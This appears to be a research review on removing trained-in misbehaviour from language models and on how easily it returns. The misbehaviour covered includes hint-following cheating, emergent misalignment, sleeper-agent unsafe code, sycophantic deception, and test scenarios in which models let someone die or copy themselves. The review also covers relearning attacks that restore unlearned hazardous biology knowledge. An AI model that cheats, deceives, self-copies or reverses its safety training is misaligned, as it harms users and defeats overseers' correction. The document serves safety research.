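| Self-distillation, which uses the model as its own teacher | 0–70% | Almost completely on Qwen |
| GRPO and PPO, an older RL method | 0–98% | Every sycophancy run, and every run on Qwen and GPT-OSS |
| DPO | 0–68% | Eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour |

The effect of RL depended heavily on the random seed. On Llama, GRPO cut the grading-code cheating by 82% with one seed, 77% with another and not at all with a third. In the failed runs, the answers within each group were uniform, so the reward gave no training signal at any step.

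The experimenters also sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions from each of two corrupted Llama models at ordinary settings. Neither gave an honest answer, but GRPO later repaired one and had no effect on the other. Zero honest answers in 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. A model that is honest 1% of the time produces a mixed group of eight about once in 13 tries, compared with about once in 12,500 for a model that is honest 0.001% of the time. Two models can therefore both appear completely corrupted in a test this size even if RL can repair only one of them.

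Sampling more randomly sometimes helped. With groups of eight, it let GRPO remove the metadata cheating completely, but with groups of 16, GRPO again didn't reduce the cheating at all. The report's explanation is that extra samples dilute the signal. The difference seems more likely to be due to chance, since larger groups are more likely to contain an honest answer.

DPO failed in nearly every setting tested, including 36 combinations of β, training length, model and behaviour. Some failures are unsurprising because the models strongly preferred the hack. But the reported loss on GPT-OSS fell from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard DPO loss can't go below zero, so those runs either used a different loss or recorded a different quantity.

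Zhang and colleagues had more success with DPO. They suggest that it generalises well because it compares answers without making the model copy particular tokens. Their models also wrote free-form replies instead of choosing one letter almost every time, so the preference DPO had to overturn was probably weaker.

The GPT-OSS results provide little evidence about reversing learned behaviour, because that model already followed the pointers 88% to 98% of the time before anyone taught it to. SFT reduced this to about 10%. In the control experiments, SFT reduced cheating to between 26% and 34% in models that had been taught it, while models that had never learned it cheated 33% to 44% of the time. The residual rate, measured against those untaught models, was therefore zero or negative. The report calls this erasure, but nobody retrained the models on cheating to see how easily it would return.

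### Bringing broad misalignment back

He and Jiang's team did run that test. Besides the hint-following model, they studied a GPT-OSS-20B model in which training on insecure code had caused emergent misalignment. Of its answers to Betley's eight questions, 29.5% were misaligned. They repaired the model with 500 everyday questions and safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, then trained it on the insecure code again.

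In the single run that He and colleagues reported in May, SFT reduced misalignment to 3.62%, but 6,000 insecure examples raised it to 17.38%. With GRPO and no SFT, misalignment stayed below 1% up to the same number of examples. The averages over three seeds that they published in November make SFT look less fragile.

| Treatment | Before more insecure code | After 6,000 examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
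| None (model never misaligned) | 1.5% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| SFT to recognise its own writing | 5.2% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Inoculation prompt during the original bad training | 3.4% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| SFT on safe answers | 3.8% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

PEARL is the team's own method. After SFT on safe answers, the model became misaligned again more slowly than a never-misaligned model did the first time, so SFT was fragile only compared with RL.

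This seems to conflict with the faster relearning that Huang, Chen and Dong found, but the untouched comparison model had not seen the 500 safe answers. Those answers may have protected the repaired model and hidden any tendency to relearn faster. The self-recognition row supports this explanation, because that repair contained no safety advice and the model afterwards became misaligned about as quickly as the untouched one. Giving the untouched model the same 500 safe answers before the insecure code would test the explanation directly.

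SFT's weakness may also be specific to GPT-OSS. On Qwen3 8B, SFT and GRPO both kept misalignment near or below 2%, even after 30,000 insecure examples, while the untouched model reached 13% or 14%.

GPT-4o mini graded the final test and had also scored GRPO's and PEARL's answers during training, which may have given those two methods another advantage. He et al. therefore regraded the answers with three other models. PEARL stayed below 1.5% with all three. GRPO's lead over SFT was less certain. With one of the three, GRPO was at 13.3% and SFT at 17.1% after 18,000 examples.

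### How PEARL works

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) trains a model to recover from answers that have already started to go wrong. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them may still behave badly. PEARL is an attempt by He and Jiang's team to address this weakness.

Suppose a repaired model starts a bad answer only 0.1% of the time, but finishes 95% of those it starts. If later training raises the share of bad starts to 30%, the model will give bad answers 28.5% of the time. If the repair had also taught it to abandon all but 5% of bad starts, that figure would be only 1.5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a repair can last better in one model than in another, even when their test results look equally clean.

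The method has three stages:

1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each training prompt. A judge picks out the bad ones, and the developers store them.
2. The developers may give the model a short round of SFT on good answers.
3. In the RL stage, the model answers each prompt from several starting points. One is the bare prompt. The others are stored bad answers, each cut off at a random place, which the model has to continue.

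For example, the cheating model might have to continue from a sentence about noticing the hint and deciding to trust it. It is rewarded only if it still reaches the correct answer. For broad misalignment, the reward is the judge's rating of the continuation.

The model writes four or eight continuations from each starting point, and PEARL compares them only with each other. This prevents the easy case, where the model starts from the bare prompt, from dominating the update. PEARL skips any group of continuations whose scores are nearly identical. It also leaves the stored text out of the update, so the model doesn't learn to write the bad opening itself.

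### Which part of PEARL makes it durable

To separate the effect of the bad openings from that of RL, He and colleagues used the same openings in SFT, following each with a fixed sentence that changed course and then a good answer. Misalignment fell to 1.6% but rose to 12.5% after training on 18,000 insecure examples, so without RL the bad openings did little to make the improvement last.

RL removed much of the misalignment even without the openings. PEARL needs up to three times as many sampled answers as ordinary GRPO, so the team also ran GRPO with 24 answers per prompt to match PEARL's total. Neither run began with SFT. After 18,000 insecure examples, 1.5% of answers were misaligned with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL, or about 12 answers and one answer out of 800. That difference is much smaller than the one between SFT and either form of RL.

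In the May runs, starting with SFT seems to have made GRPO's effect less durable. GRPO after SFT reached 4.9% misalignment at 6,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for GRPO alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison needs repeating.

RL had no such advantage on the hint-following model. After 2,000 new examples of cheating, GPT-OSS followed hints on 35.5% of questions when repaired with SFT, 36.3% with GRPO, and 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen3 4B, SFT was the most durable of the three. He et al. attribute this to the correction data, which covered exactly the hints that caused the cheating.

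The hint-following behaviour may also have returned faster than the equal dataset sizes suggest. The original training made three passes over its examples, in about 190 steps. The retraining made one pass, in about 16 larger steps, and still produced about two-thirds of the original increase in the SFT-repaired model. Nobody measured how quickly the original training took effect, so the exact relearning speed is unknown.

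### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies differ most in how uniform the misbehaviour was. The models in the five-method report initially cheated on nearly every try, while He and Jiang's GPT-OSS model followed hints on about 70% of questions. If that model had been equally likely to cheat on every question, about three-quarters of its groups of four answers would have contained both cheating and honest answers. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it could learn from these mixed groups, and it cut the cheating to 6.6%.

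The reward in the misalignment experiment gave RL even more information. It was a rating from 0 to 100, so it could give different scores to two bad answers that a correct-or-incorrect reward would score the same.

Both groups agree that SFT has to come before RL when a model misbehaves every time. He and colleagues therefore ran a round of SFT before RL on a sleeper agent that wrote unsafe code every time it saw its trigger.

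Qwen3 4B is a harder case. It followed hints on 72% of questions, so it should have produced some mixed groups, yet GRPO alone left the rate at 75%. Its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 47% to 25%. He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the model's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that received no training signal would have kept its old accuracy. After one pass of SFT, GRPO reduced hint-following to 1.3%.

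The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as success. SFT did well immediately after the repair in both comparisons. It looked weak only when He and Jiang's team trained the misbehaviour back in. The five-method comparison tested durability only with benign training, and SFT looked even better under that test.

### The same benign training after different repairs

In the five-method experiment, every model that had undergone repair, even where the repair had failed, was trained further on ordinary questions. The table gives the average cheating rate for Qwen and Llama across the three behaviours.

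| First repair | Before | After benign SFT | After benign DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 33% | 52% |
| PPO | 67% | 35% | 70% |
| GRPO | 70% | 35% | 73% |
| Self-distillation | 82% | 36% | 86% |
| DPO | 89% | 36% | 96% |

Under benign SFT, models that started 42 points apart ended within four points of each other. Models that had never learned to cheat ended between 28% and 30% after the same kind of training, though those figures come from separate control runs. This is evidence against a second stable state under SFT, according to the convergence test that ecologists use.

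The differences remained under both DPO and benign GRPO. Benign GRPO took SFT-repaired models from 41% to 30%, but DPO-repaired models only from 98% to 93%. So the effect of a model's history can range from almost invisible to decisive, depending on the kind of further training. The persistence under DPO and GRPO looks like the flat shelf from the two-answer model.

DPO also raised the cheating rate slightly after every repair. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) similarly reports that DPO often strengthened a trait from one training cycle to the next, while SFT rarely did. By the fourth cycle of DPO, the models' sentences had become much shorter.

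Benign SFT lowered cheating from 89% to 36% even though it was not designed as a repair, which suggests that the planted behaviour was fragile. Part of SFT's success in the first stage may therefore be the kind of accidental erasure that Basani and colleagues warned about.

In He and Jiang's experiments, the effect of benign training depended on the model. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, Qwen3 4B followed hints on 4% to 5% of questions, whether it had first been repaired with SFT, GRPO or PEARL. GRPO alone had left it at 75%. The same training roughly doubled GPT-OSS's rate after each repair, to 12.4% after GRPO and 4.1% after PEARL. The original GPT-OSS had followed hints on 26% of questions, so the benign training may have restored some of its earlier behaviour. Emergent misalignment did not return under this training, and in the SFT-repaired model it fell from 3.6%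 to 0.9%.

A repair is also recent training, so later training can weaken it just as it weakens misbehaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested a version of Qwen3 32B that other researchers had trained on answers written by Claude to make it less self-interested. In test scenarios, this version was less likely than the original to let someone die or to copy itself elsewhere. Benign SFT on the model's own answers undid up to 88% of that improvement. The loss was at most 39% in a version trained on documents explaining the intended values before the corrective answers. These are single runs, but they suggest that what a model learns before corrective training can make the correction last longer.

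### The cost in ability

A method can remove misbehaviour by damaging the model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its bad answers, reduced hint-following in Qwen3 4B to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly. SFT followed by GRPO did less harm, reducing hint-following to 1.3% while accuracy on questions without hints fell from the original model's 54% to 41%. SFT alone left hint-following at 3.9% and accuracy at 47%, and PEARL left them at 1.6% and 50%.

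How much SFT harms a model's abilities depends on who wrote the training answers. de la Fuente and Conmy found that the Claude-written answers lowered Qwen3 32B's score on a hard science test. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions from the start of training prevented most of the loss and kept the intended behaviour. Answers from another Claude model to the same ordinary questions did not help, so the benefit came from Qwen's own way of writing. Adding Qwen's answers only at the end restored its ability but weakened the new behaviour.

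*how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft* describes removing backdoors by training on another model's answers, then training briefly on answers from the original backdoored model. The second step often restored ability lost in the first without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. It requires some trust in the backdoored model, because an attacker could make it produce harmful training data.

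### Self-distillation without a teacher

A developer without a stronger model or a reliable judge might train a misaligned model on its own answers. Training on an unfiltered sample of those answers would not change the model on average, so two experimenters kept only the more likely words at each point in an answer, hoping to exclude rare misaligned continuations. They tried this on a Qwen2.5 14B model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

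Ten rounds reduced misaligned answers from 17.5% to 13.5%. With 400 answers per test, this drop could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). A milder version of the model improved more clearly, from 10.2% to 5.8%. In a version whose misalignment the experimenters had amplified, the rate rose from 15.2% to 19.0%, which could also be chance.

The pattern makes sense if self-distillation strengthens whatever is already common. The cut-off removed dictators' names in the milder model, where they were very unlikely choices for a dinner party, but in the amplified model they were likely enough to stay in the training data. Self-distillation may therefore remove what is left of a bad behaviour that has mostly been trained out, but it can't be relied on as the first step.

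### How much the repairer has to know

Both comparisons relied on detailed knowledge of the fault. The training to remove the cheating used the same type of question and the same misleading pointers, but with correct answers. PEARL also needs a judge that can recognise the misbehaviour, so it would be hard to use on a subtle or rare fault. The misalignment experiment was more realistic, because the safe answers did not mention insecure code.

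He and colleagues tested what happens when the repair targets the wrong fault. The two faults were hint-following and the sleeper agent's unsafe code, and each repair used data for only one of them.

| Repair | Follows hints | Writes unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 100% |
| SFT against hint-following | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| GRPO against hint-following | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| PEARL against hint-following | 1.6% | 46.5% |
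| SFT against unsafe code | 88.2% | 36.5% |
| GRPO against unsafe code | 4.4% | 40.5% |
| Original model, for comparison | 20.3% | 45.5% |

SFT removed little beyond the fault it targeted. GRPO and PEARL, each after a short round of SFT, reduced both behaviours to about the original model's level or below. If this result holds up, RL would be the better choice for a developer who suspects a model has other, undiscovered faults.

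But the result depended on updating all the weights. When the team trained only a LoRA, training against hint-following with GRPO and PEARL left the rate of unsafe code at 89.5% and 87.5%, hardly better than SFT. Most of the other repairs of GPT-OSS in He and Jiang's work also used LoRAs, both to teach the misbehaviour and to remove it. The models in both comparisons had at most about 20 billion weights, and all of them had learned their misbehaviour from examples rather than by discovering a hack during RL.

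## Unlearned knowledge and how easily it is relearned

He and Jiang's team tested their repairs by training the misbehaviour back in. Researchers in the neighbouring field of machine unlearning have run this kind of test for several years, mostly on knowledge. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it acts as if it had never been trained on certain data. It began as a way to honour requests to delete personal data. Researchers now also try it on copyrighted books and on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

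Researchers compare unlearned models with an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost far too much, so unlearning methods are designed to get the same result with a little further training. They use a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

### Three families of methods

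Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the model's loss on the forget set, usually while lowering the loss on the retain set, by minimising

−L_forget + α · L_retain

where a larger α protects more of the retained knowledge. The trouble is that L_forget has no upper limit. In the two-answer model, gradient ascent lowers the log-odds of an unwanted answer at a speed of 1 − p, so it pushes hardest when the answer has almost disappeared. SFT on a good answer, by contrast, slows down by itself. This may be why gradient ascent left He and Jiang's Qwen model unable to answer hinted questions.

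Preference-style losses make the push fade. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is essentially DPO with a rejected answer and no preferred one. Its loss is

−(2/β) · ln σ(−βr)

where r is the change in the unwanted answer's log-probability since unlearning began. At the start, when r is zero, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, it is 24% as strong by the time r reaches −20, and about 1% as strong at −50.

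The third family of methods scrambles the model's internal representations. The best-known, representation misdirection (RMU), trains certain layers so that text like the forget set pushes their activity in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. *K-Bench* (2026) also covers methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights, for example by filtering its reasoning. These methods preserve general ability but may leave the unwanted knowledge in the model.

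### Telling hidden knowledge from lost knowledge

A model that fails a quiz after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of loss, in which the mutual information between the model's weights and the answer is zero. Suppose unlearning removed the World Health Organization's founding date, 1948. Under this definition, the weights would not differ in any predictable way if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead.

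Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights or only hides it, so Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on 628 questions about those facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the first set contains almost no information about the second, any knowledge of the second set that comes back must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

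The unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, most of the knowledge survived. When the unlearned models and the original model were given the same retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original on these facts. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. If the original scored 65% and the unlearned model 57%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered 80% of the original's accuracy above chance.

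The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birthdays of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so there was very little left to recover. Only RMU left most of the birthdays recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, habits learned in fine-tuning may also be easier to remove, but the evidence comes from a single dataset.

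If retraining a model on some of the facts it unlearned brings back the others, the model still contained them. If the others don't come back, they may still be there, because unlearning might have hidden each fact in a different part of the network.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, published a few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that retraining could restore a fact even when the new text did not contain it. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When they asked which character campaigns for house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After retraining, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

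Such attempts succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. The same was true of the titles of books by invented authors, which were also recently learned. So facts learned in fine-tuning can come back too if unlearning stops early.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary safety training. Their starting model, Zephyr 7B, answered 64.4% of a set of questions on hazardous biology correctly. They tested versions protected by two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and by DPO training to refuse such questions, then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set.

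| Protection | Accuracy with protection | After ten retain-set examples | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. Unlearning was therefore about as easy to undo as teaching the model to refuse, and RMU was the easiest of the three to undo.

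### Methods since 2024

Newer methods slow relearning but have not stopped it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) still described the reason for the quick recovery of unlearned knowledge as poorly understood.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) partly explains why harmless text can bring unlearned knowledge back. Similarity to the forget set in sentence structure matters more than similarity in topic. Varying the sentence structure of the forget set made unlearning faster and suppressed this kind of recovery.

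*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports on a Zephyr model trained with NPO to unlearn hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model answered 26% of the test questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Retraining on 60 examples raised its accuracy to 63%. A version trained with an extra term to slow relearning reached only 36%.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the optimiser so that it updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. When combined with NPO, this method kept a model close to the oracle throughout relearning, although the test used only a tenth of the forget set.

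A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) checked for this by teaching unlearned models a new task, sorting news stories. Models unlearned with its method recovered less of the unlearned knowledge under both harmful and harmless retraining, and learned the new task better, than models unlearned without it.

These methods are hard to rank because researchers test them in different ways. Deeb and Roger found that one method built to resist retraining failed once they tried enough learning rates. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests for nine kinds of tampering, which it applies to 21 open models.

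### The same outputs with different histories

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that making an unlearned model's answers match the oracle's almost perfectly doesn't prevent these failures. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models almost completely agreed.

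When trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training history can matter even when it doesn't show in behaviour. The copies had the same teacher and gave almost the same outputs, so the difference in relearning came from their starting weights. Huang, Chen and Dong found the same kind of hidden trace in models that had been misaligned and then realigned, but their experiment was less well controlled.

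The result also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the unlearned model by training a randomly initialised network to copy it. The copies relearned far more slowly than the models they had copied, and some came close to the oracle. The benefit depends on how well the original model was unlearned. In one arithmetic experiment, RMU had unlearned multiplication and division poorly and damaged addition and subtraction, and distilling that model helped less.

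Distillation into a fresh network costs nearly as much as training from scratch. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

w_new = (1 − α) · w + α · β · N

Here w is a weight in the unlearned model, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old weight to erase. The researchers then trained the damaged model to behave like the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, small models resisted relearning as well as an oracle did, using 60–80% as much compute.

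The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the damaged model too little, using only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also blends a model's weights with random ones to delay relearning.

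### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the problem in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. They made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. It then recognised about half of them, as did a classifier that had never seen them. After further training on only the pictures it was supposed to keep, the first classifier's accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the one that had never seen them stayed at about 50%.

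The methods that best resisted relearning had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to every weight and then retraining on the retain set, and separately tried a loss term that rewards distance from the original model. Both made the forgotten pictures much harder to recover, but the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes whether distance is a sufficient guide to resistance in language models.

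Tamper-resistant training takes a more direct approach. At each step, developers simulate a short retraining attempt, then adjust the model so that the attempt would achieve less. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the best-known version, TAR, made their classifiers no more resistant to retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found TAR struggled against fine-tuning in language models and made them less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate.

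### Never learning it in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no measurable loss of unrelated ability. A more selective version, which passed suspect documents to a small classifier, added less than 1% to the computing required.

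The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles internal representations.

Filtering did not stop models from using a passage with the answer when the prompt contained one. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage. Adding documents with false information did not help either, and in fine-tuning it often raised the models' scores. Filtering also can't repair an existing model unless its developers pretrain it again.

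### Knowing how to cheat and being disposed to cheat

A coding model that has stopped tampering with tests still has the knowledge to do it. A useful model needs that knowledge to edit test files when a user asks and to spot tampering in other people's code. Training out the tampering therefore has to change when the model uses the knowledge, without removing it.

Relearning tests are harder to interpret for dispositions than for facts. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some facts and test it on others because learning one date doesn't reveal another. But examples of cheating on one task can teach a model to cheat on many, and emergent misalignment is an extreme case of this. If a repaired model cheats again after a few examples, they may have revived the old habit or taught a new one. The only way to tell is to give the same examples to a model that never had the habit.

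O'Brien and colleagues tested models that others had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain to behave harmfully. They suggest that filtering works differently for facts and tendencies because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular document. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it reliably, a hypothesis that fits the results.

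It probably doesn't apply to every stage of training. Filtering a few cheating answers out of the fine-tuning data prevented hacking in Khalifa's experiment, but those answers demonstrated the exact hack. A general inclination to take shortcuts would be much harder to filter out.

### Unlearning sycophancy

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to make models unlearn a disposition while keeping their knowledge. They used two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and a Qwen 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the system prompt made pleasing the user the goal, both models often agreed with a user's false claim, even though they answered the same question correctly without that pressure. Most of the training data were cases like this, and the rest came from prompts that pressed the model to lie about facts.

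NPO made the deceptive answers less likely without specifying what should replace them. QwQ often dropped the false claim but kept the flattery. A second method trained the models to give their own neutral answer under pressure. This removed nearly all the deception but also taught them to ignore the system prompt. They stopped following harmless instructions and gave away secrets they had been asked to keep.

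Tang and Khanna's method, PACT, adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides to answer truthfully anyway. It also trains the model on ordinary system prompts, including ones with requests for secrecy.

| Method | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Deceptive answers, R1 model | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, R1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
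| None | 66.6% | 50.4% | 27 | 28 |
| NPO | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 | 25 |
| Copying neutral answers | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 1.0% | 2.5% | 28 | 25 |

After PACT, QwQ answered 73.1% of questions correctly under pressure and 73.4% without pressure. So training can largely suppress a disposition and leave the related knowledge intact. The effect may also extend to cases where the model isn't explicitly told to please the user. In Tang and Khanna's tests without a system prompt, training on neutral answers reduced QwQ's rate of giving in to the user from 8.8% to zero. They did not repeat that test with PACT.

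The deception came back quickly. Ten training steps on deceptive answers to ten new questions raised the automatically counted deception rate from 2.9% to 71.8% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 77.7% in the R1 model. Tests of the models' internal activity suggested that this happened because the models still detected the pressure, and the earlier training had added a correction in the late layers that a few steps could cancel.

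Tang and Khanna also gave the deceptive examples to the original models, which then gave in on 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously been honest. Tang and Khanna conclude that the repaired models relearned more readily. The comparison is uneven because it covers only the questions on which the original models had already withstood the pressure. If their other answers stayed the same, the original models would have given in on about 84% and 75% of all questions, not far from the rates for the repaired models. A fairer control would be a model that had never been sycophantic, but both original models had been.

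Simulating the retraining in advance made the removal last longer. Combining this simulation with the method that copies neutral answers kept deception at 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the R1 model after ten steps of retraining on the original deceptive examples. In QwQ, the protection failed at 25 steps. The simulation also made each training step take ten times as much computation and left the models even less responsive to their prompts.

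*RepSelect* (2026) found a similar pattern with a tendency to give harmful answers about animals. Existing methods suppressed the tendency as well as the paper's own method did, but relearning completely reversed their effect. The same existing methods could remove hardly any knowledge of hazardous biology without damaging the model. In these experiments, a disposition was easier to suppress than knowledge, but the suppression was no more lasting.

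### Which findings carry over

Lee's finding about models with matching outputs carries over best to dispositions, because the experiment didn't depend on the lost ability being factual. Passing a behavioural test therefore can't show that either knowledge or a disposition has been removed.

The finding that unrelated training can restore what was removed applies less well to misbehaviour. Training on ten examples from the retain set restored most of Zephyr's hazardous knowledge, but in Tang and Khanna's tests, 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers barely affected the removal of deception. That was a mild test, since supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers changes little, and text from another source might have done more. But He and Jiang's team had mixed results with benign training.

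One possible reason for the difference is that facts from pretraining remain useful for predicting text, so almost any further training may help uncover them. Unrelated data usually give a model no incentive to flatter or cheat, but a flawed reward does. A developer who repairs a model and then resumes RL with a reward that has another loophole may therefore be running a relearning attack by accident.

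Distillation might remove a disposition more thoroughly than fine-tuning, because a fresh network learns only from its teacher's outputs. If the teacher misbehaves only after a trigger that never appears in the distillation data, the new network would see no examples of the misbehaviour. But it would copy any misbehaviour the teacher showed on ordinary prompts. Lee and colleagues tested abilities, not dispositions, so this remains a prediction.

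Even completely removing a disposition to misbehave would only make the model as hard to corrupt as it was the first time, which is less protection than complete removal would give against dangerous knowledge. A model needs a large amount of text to learn a subject it has never read about, but it usually already knows enough to cheat even if it has never done so. Training on insecure code misaligned even He and Jiang's untouched GPT-OSS model, which had no earlier misalignment to revive.

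## What developers report from released models

When a company finds a fault in a released model, it has to act within days and seldom runs the control experiments that would show what its fix did. Developers' accounts of these fixes are still useful because they cover much larger models than most experiments do, and faults that nobody introduced on purpose.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward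 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, and three new signals each score it 0.15 points above. Adding any one of the new signals still leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.15, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.15, and RL starts to reinforce flattery.

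OpenAI's launch checks for the GPT‑4o update did not include a test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It was still testing other fixes when it announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

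Restoring the old version solved the problem for users, but it also means nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the flattery would have faded if the company had dropped the user ratings and kept training.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, a grader scored answers for sycophancy and OpenAI used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040; lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common in the fast version than in GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

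An opposing incentive seems to work at this scale, as it did in controlled experiments on smaller models. But OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o in use that summer, not with the version it had withdrawn. GPT-5 may also have learned what the grader rewards. The improvement with real users is evidence against that, but weaker evidence if OpenAI measured it with a similar grader.

A model's average rate of sycophancy can be much lower than its rate on particular subjects. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

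Progress on related faults has not been steady either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model cut unsatisfactory responses to users in distress and similar cases by 65–80%. GPT-5.1 then scored lower on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 improved on those scores. The lower scores could mean either that a suppressed fault returned in GPT-5.1 or that its training did less to prevent the fault.

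### The goblin habit

OpenAI's most detailed account of a trained-in fault, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns a harmless one. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

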